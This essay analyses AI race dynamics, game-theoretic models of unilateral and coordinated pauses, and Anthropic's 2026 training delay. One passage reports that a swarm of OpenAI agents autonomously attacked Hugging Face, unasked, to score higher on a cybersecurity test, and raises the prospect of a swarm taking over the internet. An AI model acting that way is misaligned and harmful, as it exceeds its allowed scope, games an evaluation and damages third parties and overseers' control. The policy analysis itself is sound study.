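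Pacing fails at a low hazard and can survive at a high one, however long the lag. In the middle range, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With a longer lag, the companies are back in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because both prefer pacing but each gains by secretly racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal models could shorten the lag. A company that lets them in makes it safer for its rivals to slow down, even before it slows down itself.

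This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge increases danger, because the two models differ in what companies learn and whether they can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose precautions once, and learning that a rival is close can increase risk by giving them a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, and knowing who is keeping to a limit helps make the limit stable because each company knows that the other will notice if it breaks the arrangement.

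In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study companies that cannot restart once they stop. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if its rival does. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all competitors paused too. Such statements are not binding, but they are what one would expect from people facing a coordination problem.

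If each company sees immediately when the other stops, backward reasoning prevents an endless race. At a certain level of danger, a company racing alone would want to stop. Its rival knows this, so the rival can stop first and expect the company to follow. If the companies are slow to learn that the other has stopped, one may continue for too long after the other stops, and then racing forever can be an equilibrium.

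The outcome also depends on how much each company trusts that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two companies willing to stop almost never race forever. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because it tempts each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

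### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

One might expect a large enough danger to stop a race by itself. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not if the catastrophe would hit everyone equally. Two players can deploy a powerful AI worth V at a cost of I. The AI is aligned with probability π, and otherwise causes a loss of D to both players. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

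Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

A player prefers to go first if the upper payoff is larger. The loss from catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the player deploys once V exceeds I/π, which is 1.25 if the cost is 1 and the chance of alignment is 80%. But deployment is worth its risks only when the upper payoff is above zero. That requires V to exceed 6.25 if the loss from catastrophe is 20, and 51.25 if it is 200. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and this higher threshold the suicide region, where players deploy although they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens this region, because players still deploy once V exceeds 1.25.

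Players who think they are safer than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a player expects its own system to have an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's a 70% chance, going first lowers the expected chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If a catastrophe means a loss of 20, going first is worth 2, which is enough to justify deploying an AI with no economic value.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a similar shared loss. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the country wins. Pausing slows a country down but makes a later win completely safe. The country that is ahead is more likely, but not certain, to win. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and compares the cost of catastrophe with it.

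Suppose that the winner takes everything, uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels the paper considers, and the leading country's advantage is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 it would lose by pausing. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to 5.7%, because only a win by the follower is now dangerous. The formulas imply that the leader will pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.35 times as bad as a safe win is good, and that the follower will also pause once this ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses alone, a situation the paper calls Subversion.

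The two papers differ over whether waiting can make the outcome safer. In Tan's comparison, a player that waits lets its rival deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment, so it gives up the prize without avoiding any of the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the winner's own precautions determine the chance of catastrophe, and a leader that pauses may still win. The harm from a catastrophe therefore no longer cancels out of the comparison, because the leader's choice changes how likely it is. In Tan's paper, too, the leader could weigh the full danger and wait if reliable monitoring showed that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time.

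Both assumptions are extreme. A pause would not make an AI system completely safe, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing country might still build its own system later, which would reduce the value of the leader's caution. But most rivals are not ready to deploy as soon as a leader hesitates. The situation is closer to the model in which leaders pause alone when the leader has a large, visible lead and uses the time productively.

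The same formulas give a less favourable result when developers are level. Neither would pause alone unless a catastrophe was about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, but each would pause if the other did once that ratio passed about 1.6. Competing American companies are probably closer to this case than the United States is in its race with China, because their leads are short and often change hands. At levels of danger where a country with a comfortable lead would pause on its own, these companies may therefore need assurance that their rivals will pause too.

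Rivals are also more likely to hold back if they lose less by coming second. In the example with two teams that know each other's capabilities, halving enmity lowers the risk of disaster from 42% to 23%. If a head start counted half as much in Gan's contest, the three companies would cut their research share from 50% to 8%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. In Tan's model, an agreement to split the winnings equally removes any reason to deploy first, provided the loser believes the winner will pay.

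## When partial restraint raises the risk

Restraint by one developer can make catastrophe more likely than if nobody had held back. The leader might slow down at the wrong moment, or a less careful developer might take the lead. Compute that builds up during a pause might cause a burst of rapid progress afterwards. A careful developer might also lose the money and influence it needs to make the rest of the field safer.

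### Slowing down late

Gan compares several rules for a leading country whose rival keeps racing. Two of them are versions of proposals by the AI Futures Project. Under the first, a monthly risk ceiling, the leader runs at full speed until its own monthly risk reaches the limit, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the spare compute into safety research. Under the second, the leader's researchers may use only older AI models. The ceiling lowers the risk posed by the leader's systems from 75% to 65%, but it raises the global risk, which also counts the follower's systems, from 80% to 97%. The older-models rule lowers the risk posed by the leader's systems to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%.

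Those global figures assume first-arrival closure, and the table's last column gives the results under independent closure.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Global risk, first-arrival closure | Part caused by the leader | Part caused by the follower | Global risk, independent closure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races | 80% | 67 | 13 | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49 | 47 | 99% |
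| Only older models for research | 87% | 51 | 36 | 97% |
| 2.5% of compute on capability, 5% on safety | 57% | 24 | 33 | 83% |
| 5% on capability, 25% on safety | 41% | 11 | 31 | 86% |
| 0.85% on capability, 25% on safety | 67% | 4 | 64 | 67% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 19 | 10 | 94% |

The ceiling and the older-models rule hardly slow the leader while its systems are weak. The follower can therefore copy a fast-moving frontier and soon becomes highly capable. When the leader slows down, the follower narrows the gap, with no limit on its own hazard and less safety knowledge. At one point under the ceiling, the follower could catch a halted leader in only 1.5 months. It then runs highly capable systems throughout the extra months the leader takes to finish. Gan's figures imply that the follower's own risk over the whole period rises from about 20% to about 90%, while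 the leader's own risk falls by only ten points.

With fixed shares of 5% for capability and 25% for safety, Gan's equations give a takeoff period of about 33 months instead of 18. Of the 15 extra months, 14 fall in the first half of the climb, when the follower has little that is dangerous to copy. The larger safety share also helps, since it would lower the risk to 57% even without a slowdown. But a leader can slow down too much. With a capability share of 0.85%, it takes 47 months and barely stays ahead, and the follower causes nearly all of the remaining risk.

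Under independent closure, no rule in the table does worse than racing. The follower goes through every dangerous level anyway, so the leader's delay doesn't expose the world to any extra danger. Late slowing backfires in this model only because an early finish by the leader would have protected everyone. Anyone who doubts that it would has much less reason to fear a late slowdown. The lowest risk now comes from the slowest leader in the table, because the follower has less to copy and more time to build its own safety knowledge.

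These results leave out the AI Futures Project's main reason for slowing late, which is that better AI systems may speed up safety research. In a separate model with a single developer, Gan tries ten sets of assumptions about safety research and hazard. Fixed compute shares lower the risk in all ten, by between 15 and 71 points. The ceiling's effect ranges from raising the risk by 24 points to lowering it by 74, and it works well when safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. So even without a rival, slowing late could raise or lower the risk, depending on how safety research goes.

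The AI Futures Project's ceiling would also be more flexible than Gan's. The project would set it at a level the United States could achieve alone, and might relax it if China sped up. It also concedes that spending more time at low capability might be better if companies can't prevent rivals from stealing or distilling their models. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough research notes on how a responsible leading company should act, describes a case in which American companies coordinate but have poor security, and China advances mostly by using leaked models and methods. Slowing down early is then "basically free", and the American companies could match the pace China would set on its own.

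Time spent on security can lengthen a lead. If American companies race to superhuman AI with weak security, China might obtain it almost immediately. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it reaches superhuman AI. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lets a leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. The global risk after the longest such pause falls from 29% to 18%, and the extra months account for more than half of that reduction.

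### A less careful successor

If a leader pauses for longer than its rival needs to catch up, the rival may finish first. Suppose that the leader would cause a catastrophe with probability 20% and the follower with probability 40%, and that only the first to finish matters. Their cumulative hazards are 0.223 and 0.511, so stepping aside multiplies the hazard by 2.29. The leader can make up for this only by using the pause to produce safety knowledge that the follower adopts. At Gan's baseline rate, m months of learning multiply the hazard by e^(−0.086m), so the pause breaks even when:

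0.511 × e^(−0.086m) = 0.223

m = ln(2.29) / 0.086 ≈ 9.6 months

Whether partial restraint raises the risk depends on how much the developers differ and how fast research lowers the hazard. The last column uses the slower rate implied by the estimates in *AI 2040*, at which 82% of the hazard remains after each extra year.

| Leader's risk | Follower's risk | Learning needed at Gan's rate | Learning needed at the slower rate |
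| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 25% | 3 months | 15 months |
| 20% | 40% | 9.6 months | 50 months |
| 20% | 60% | 16 months | 85 months |
| 75% | 85% | 3.6 months | 19 months |

These are months of learning at the ordinary rate, and all of it must reach the follower. In Gan's model, a leader that moves its capability compute into safety research learns about 2.2 times as fast, so it could produce 9.6 months' worth in about four and a half months. If the follower adopts only half of the results, the leader would need about nine months. At the slower rate, the leader would need about two years even if the follower adopted everything, which may be too late to affect the follower's most important decisions.

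The best public comparison of developers' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an advocacy group, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The most likely successors to a leading American company are other American companies with similar grades. Nationality is a poor guide to a developer's caution, since the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe.

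Nobody can convert the AI Safety Index's grades into probabilities of catastrophe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades combine governance, transparency and documented harms with technical assessment, and do not certify how safely a model performs. On existential safety, the most relevant part of the index, no company scored above C− and most scored D or lower. If every developer's plans for the worst dangers are poor, the probability of catastrophe may be closer to 75% if a careful leader stays ahead and 85% if a rival overtakes it than to 20% and 40%. The leader would then have less reason to fear being overtaken.

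The roadmap summary presents the opposite course as a serious option. A responsible company in the lead could stop improving its models, let others overtake it, put all its resources into safety and give the results to whichever company finishes first. Stopping would also show governments and competitors that its concern was genuine. One objection is that competitors might not use the safety methods properly, but the summary warns that it could be self-serving. The summary also says that few chief executives are likely to accept the plan.

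The warning seems right. Each of two rivals can believe that it would run a 20% risk and the other a 40% risk, but they can't both be correct. Such beliefs give both a reason to hurry, as in Tan's model. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. All four can use the less-careful-successor argument, but it can be true for at most some of them.

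### Compute and ideas that pile up

In Gan's models, a developer that pauses for a year restarts with four times as much compute, so its research runs twice as fast as before. Critics call this build-up of compute an overhang. In 2023, the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a pause makes sudden jumps in capability more likely, and that these jumps are especially dangerous because they give researchers poor feedback. It also predicted that alignment research would stall during a pause because researchers would have no evidence to disprove plausible but false ideas.

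Ideas and data can accumulate too. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, people would still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might prepare training data in advance. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that if AI is close, holding back software efficiency while investment and hardware keep growing can make the later takeoff much faster.

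In Gan's single-developer model, a pause does not make any capability arrive earlier, but it does make later progress faster. Suppose a developer pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff period and learns nothing about safety. It then completes the period in about 11 months instead of 18, and the dangerous second half in about two months instead of three. The risk still falls by almost five percentage points, from 75% to about 70%. Waiting with weak systems adds only 0.028 to cumulative hazard, while spending fewer months with strong ones removes 0.201. A year's pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the systems in use during the wait are already more dangerous.

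This result assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it comes. The critics think fast gains are worse, which seems more realistic, since it takes time to test a model and act on the results. Over the dangerous second half, the developer moves about 40% faster than it would have without the pause. If the extra speed made each gain more than about 25% more dangerous, the pause would raise the risk. But that threshold assumes the developer learns nothing. A year of ordinary safety research at Gan's baseline rate removes almost two thirds of the later hazard, so the extra danger from speed would have to be very large to cancel that reduction.

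The developer also doesn't have to use all its new compute for capability research. After a year's growth, it can repeat its original schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of half. In Gan's example, a developer spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats that schedule while using the other seven eighths of its compute for safety, and the risk falls from 75% to 2%. Keeping to that schedule requires either a binding limit on the restart or a developer confident enough of its lead not to hurry.

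Another answer is to restrict the build-up of hardware. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay, favours a worldwide pause that would also cover building the hardware most useful for large training runs, but is less certain that a partial pause would be good. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal for countries to agree that any compute added after their deal will be destroyed if the deal breaks down. Each country could hold kill switches for its rivals' new data centres, or the countries could build the new data centres in third countries.

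The AI Futures Project considers such measures less important for a restriction on one country, which would probably last only about a year. Developers outside the restriction also keep using their compute, so less of it sits idle worldwide. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a long pause by all developers than to a short pause by a few.

### Lost money and influence

A leading developer can make the whole field safer. The roadmap summary suggests that such a developer could use its AI systems to develop verification technology for international agreements, demonstrate dangers to governments, or press for rules that make competitors adopt its safety methods. A developer that has fallen behind has less impressive systems to demonstrate and less money to spend. If a developer falls behind because it restrained itself, and it would otherwise have helped bring about a rule for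 everyone, its restraint could make the field less safe overall.

How much money a developer loses by restricting capabilities depends on what the restriction requires. A customers-only pause preserves revenue for a while, but under Gan's plan for lowering the risk to 2%, the developer serves no customers for 30 months. Customers lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because the services become much better later. A country might accept that loss, but a company with no income for two and a half years would probably not survive. A shorter learning period of 7.5 months reduces the five-year loss to 4.1%.

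A company that restrains itself may lose influence over whether a common rule passes. In Gan's model of three racing companies, the risk falls from 75% to 57% if one nearly stops, and to 6% if a common rule binds all three. If there is a 50% chance of such a rule while the company stays at the frontier, the average risk is 40.5%. Stopping then raises the risk only if it lowers the chance of a rule below about 32%. If that chance was less than 26% to begin with, stopping lowers the risk even if it rules out a common rule entirely. One company is rarely responsible for more than a third of the chance that a law will pass, so the argument for staying at the frontier to keep influence holds only for a company with unusual political weight.

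Staying at the frontier also doesn't guarantee that a company will use its influence for safety. The Future of Life Institute found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public statements did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Restraint that requires a company to give something up can itself persuade governments, according to the roadmap summary. Unless a company commits in advance to the conditions under which it will slow down, it can postpone restraint indefinitely by arguing each year that its influence may be worth more the next.

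### Warning signs

A partial restriction is more likely to raise the risk if:

- it slows the leader only once AI systems are highly capable, while a close rival keeps racing;
- developers do little extra safety research during the delay, or rivals can't or won't use the results;
- it lasts long enough for a rival to take the lead, and there is good evidence, from someone other than the leader, that the rival is much less careful;
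- the leader's models and methods remain easy to steal or distil;
- compute keeps accumulating and nothing limits how fast developers can go when the restriction ends;
- it would remove a developer with a realistic chance of bringing about a common rule.

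## A worked case: Anthropic's restraint in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next large training run and promised to wait two weeks before using new models for certain research. No law required either step, and neither applied to other developers. Earlier in the year, the company had argued that this kind of restraint would achieve little.

### From dropping a promise to delaying a model

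In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if competitors pressed ahead. In June, it argued that a pause by one lab would mainly change who leads. It also said, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and it promised to help build the systems for a credible slowdown. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, calling for democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, to set the rules.

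By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the attack as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

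He proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second included limits on the pace of progress and required companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government help. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, so it was now calling for slower progress but had not restricted its own.

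The November measures did restrict capabilities. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier, so it could afford a delay, though it also had new shareholders to answer to.

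Under the second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and recommends a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pretraining delay changed. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter there suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, someone inside the company would probably reveal it if the pause were a sham. The estimates below assume the delay was real.

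### How six weeks shrink to days

According to Lifland, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can still test ideas on a small scale, improve their training methods and use existing models in their work. The January run will benefit from whatever they learn in the meantime, and probably from more chips. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 17% more compute.

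What Anthropic can't recover so easily is the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Suppose that the new model makes research r times as fast as before. Getting it 42 days late then sets research back by:

42 × (1 − 1/r) days

If the model speeds research up by 6%, the loss is 2.4 days, which is close to the project's figure. At 25% the loss is 8.4 days, and at 50% it is two weeks. This formula is much cruder than the project's model, but it shows that the loss depends mainly on the size of the speedup. If AI is already accelerating research as strongly as Amodei believes, one new generation might add well over 6%, and the loss might be a week or more.

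Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate. One possible reason is that some work cannot begin until the large model exists. For example, later training stages build on the pretrained model, and some problems appear only at full scale. An estimate that assumes capabilities rise smoothly would leave out part of the resulting delay.

### Waiting before using a new model

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay if Anthropic repeats the wait with each new model. Lifland gives estimates for two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the project's latest takeoff model to study when superintelligence would arrive.

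| Wait before each new model helps with capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The two sets of results agree well, but they come from the same family of models, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland also warns that the project's figures are medians of very wide distributions.

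The total delay can exceed the length of one wait because a model that arrives late starts helping with its successor late, which delays the successor further. But Gould and Bostock explain that the total delay stays modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level. If all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. The modelled delays are less than half of that. Häggström finds even the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants AI companies to stop altogether.

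Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he said could greatly reduce the risk. In their results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 times the length of the wait. At that ratio, delaying it by a year would require a wait of almost six months. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would exceed that.

These figures depend on who has to wait. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Lifland's example run includes a "leading lab" in the United States and a Chinese developer, so the estimates seem to describe a restriction on whoever leads in America and would fit a law binding all American companies. If Anthropic waits alone, it can delay the frontier only until the next company gets there. CA23 (2026),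 in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to spend on safety. A four-week delay could use up all of that lead, and if Anthropic were not ahead, its wait would not delay the frontier at all.

Anthropic counts the 14 days from the end of training, which seems to leave room for unfinished versions of a model to help with research earlier. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each saved version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training of the next version could continue during the wait, partly because pausing it would lead developers to save fewer versions for testing, and partly because better algorithms would accumulate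 during the pause.

### From days to risk

The table converts these delays into probabilities, using the earlier estimates of how much extra time reduces risk. It assumes that the risk of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, that the whole frontier is delayed by the estimated amount, and that safety research continues at its ordinary rate. It uses the later milestone and, as before, ignores the small danger of waiting itself.

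| Measure | Delay | Risk at Gan's learning rate | Risk at the slower rate from *AI 2040* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 75% | 75% |
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | 74.8% | Just under 75% |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 4 weeks | 72% | 74.5% |
| 60 to 90 day wait throughout takeoff | 3.5 to 5 months | 59% to 64% | 72% to 73% |

For Anthropic acting alone, the second and third rows are close to upper limits on the value of the delay, because delaying its own systems doesn't delay its rivals'. Even a reduction of a quarter of a percentage point may be worth Anthropic's fairly small sacrifice. But at either rate, the pretraining delay leaves more than 99% of the danger in place.

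The table leaves out the security and alignment work that Anthropic says the six weeks are for. Better security makes it harder for a follower to steal the next model, and better alignment makes that model safer however soon it arrives. Amodei's September forecast implies that a swarm able to take over the internet could appear between March and September 2027, so security work done by January would come in time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. In Gan's two-country model, a leader that raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute without any delay lowered the risk by 23 points. Anthropic is only one company and its shift is probably much smaller, but the work done during the six weeks could easily matter more than the two or three days.

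### Six weeks in a close race

In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project counts the same six weeks as a delay of only two or three days. Amodei is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while the project is estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Both could be right, because customers may wait six weeks longer for Anthropic's next model, and some may move to a rival, even if Anthropic's research ends up only a few days behind.

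Suppose instead that the project is wrong and the delay sets Anthropic's research back by the full six weeks. If Anthropic's lead is under a month, as CA23 expects, a rival will reach the next capability level first, and the frontier will move back by less than a month. In a race that close, the delay would hurt Anthropic and give everyone else little extra time.

Whether the delay was worthwhile depends largely on whether it leads to restraint by other developers, because its direct effect is so small that even a slight influence on them could outweigh it. At Gan's rate, a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days would lower the risk by 11 to 16 points. If the six-week delay raised the chance of such a law by two percentage points, that would lower the expected risk by about as much as the two or three days. The comparison also holds at the slower rate, since both effects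 shrink together.

### Would a real pause spread?

Anthropic's critics have argued for something much larger than a six-week delay. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its small-scale capabilities research. The company moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and invites other companies and countries to join. If the others do not pause, the company resumes training.

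A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, whereas a negotiated pause needs a definition that fits every company involved. Irving's company would start with its own definition and gradually adapt it as others joined. A pause might also press rivals to act on what they have said. Hassabis, for instance, would find it harder to favour a joint pause while continuing his own work if a competitor had already stopped. Governments might react as well. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute.

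Opponents reply that a company can send this signal only once. If it stops over a general worry, learns little and starts again, officials may take its next warning less seriously. Opponents think a pause would work better later, when researchers at more companies are alarmed. It would also work better, they think, when a company can point to a specific danger that people outside the industry understand, as Anthropic could with Mythos and hacking. Until then, they argue, the company can use its market share and staff to gain influence.

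The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related case in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", with no plan for what happens if everyone else keeps racing. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his argument as saying that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on having careful people inside the leading companies. If those companies stop and those people resign, that chance falls. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he expects reasonable forms of stopping to help on balance, even if the race continued.

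Alexander and Irving are mostly discussing different pauses. A company that follows Irving's plan keeps its safety staff and can restart before it has fallen far behind. This limits the time in which a less careful company could take its place, which is the main worry about a lone pause. But Irving points out that a company which promises to pause if others do must act on ambiguous evidence about their behaviour, and companies are bad at that. His own plan requires the same kind of judgment. If a rival slows hiring, cancels a training run and says nothing, the paused company has to decide whether the rival has joined the pause.

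Amodei prefers to influence others by example while continuing to compete, which he calls a race to the top. He thinks this works best for a company in the lead, but also works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that this concession weakens the case for staying in front. He also objects that a company which races to build superintelligence to set a good example encourages others to copy the racing as well as the example. And he suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's safety practices because they think it will help them get hired, which would lead competitors to overestimate how much those practices attract talent. CA23, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, nonetheless thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

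### What others did, and why

In late July, employees of the leading companies published their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief lists a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Anthropic may have influenced the signatories, since it had called for much the same thing in June. But they did not ask any company to stop alone, and Anthropic had not yet slowed down, so the letter can't show that one company's restraint spreads to others.

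OpenAI had already paused some of its training by then. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the Hugging Face attack forced the pause, and Axios reports that he called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. In this case Anthropic was the company being influenced, since Amodei gave the same attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown.

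Rivals expressed support for pacing in September, after Amodei's essay. Hassabis had already favoured a joint pause in January, so this was at most a partial change of position, and a company gives up nothing by supporting a common rule that does not yet exist. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Those results are enough to explain the decision, although it was a real sacrifice and came soon after the essay. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

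Governments had also forced some delays. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use the models but did not stop either company from training stronger ones.

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) interprets Amodei as more worried about how fast AI advances, and OpenAI's leaders as more worried about how far it gets ahead of humans. The timing makes it unlikely that OpenAI's post was a response to Anthropic's delay. The companies may have known of each other's plans, or both may have reacted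 to the same events.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a given perplexity until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version where nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing, partly because companies could game it. For instance, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would make it look less capable than it was.

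Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure covers only pretraining and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Even if a perplexity limit bound every developer, they could all still make their models more capable through reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless published the company's pretraining figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures.

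| What happened | Anthropic's earlier or simultaneous act | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses some training, by July | June call for the option to slow down | The Hugging Face attack, according to Altman |
| Employees publish their letter, July | June call for the option to slow down | Shared concern about automated AI development, perhaps with some influence from Anthropic |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Amodei's first essay | Poor results in alignment tests |
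| OpenAI proposes capability limits, 30 November | Training delay, announced the same day | Unclear, but probably not the delay |
| Anthropic publishes its pretraining figures, 4 December | – | OpenAI's publication of its own, according to Kaplan |

The last row is the clearest case of one company's act leading to another's, but OpenAI moved first, and information spread rather than restraint. Embedded evaluators are a better candidate for a practice that spread from Anthropic. Anthropic committed to them unilaterally in September, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. That order of events does not prove that Anthropic's example led to the recommendation. Evaluators also burden a company much less than a pause does, so their spread is weak evidence that rivals would copy a pause.

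None of these events tests Irving's proposal. Anthropic did not stop its capabilities research or offer to stay stopped as long as others did the same. It plans to start training in January whatever OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, so they have little to gain by delaying too. If they carry on as before, that will be little evidence of how they would respond to a company that had stopped and was waiting for them to join it.

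## Widening coverage from one country to almost everyone

The time a restriction can gain grows quickly with the number of developers it binds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to gain "at most a year or so" on its own, and thinks international agreements could gain years or even decades.

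The two estimates for the United States differ mainly because the first is close to the raw lead and the second is a catch-up time. Both measure the time until somebody else catches up, but the danger may come later, since nobody knows how far today's frontier is from superintelligence.

### Every leading company in one country

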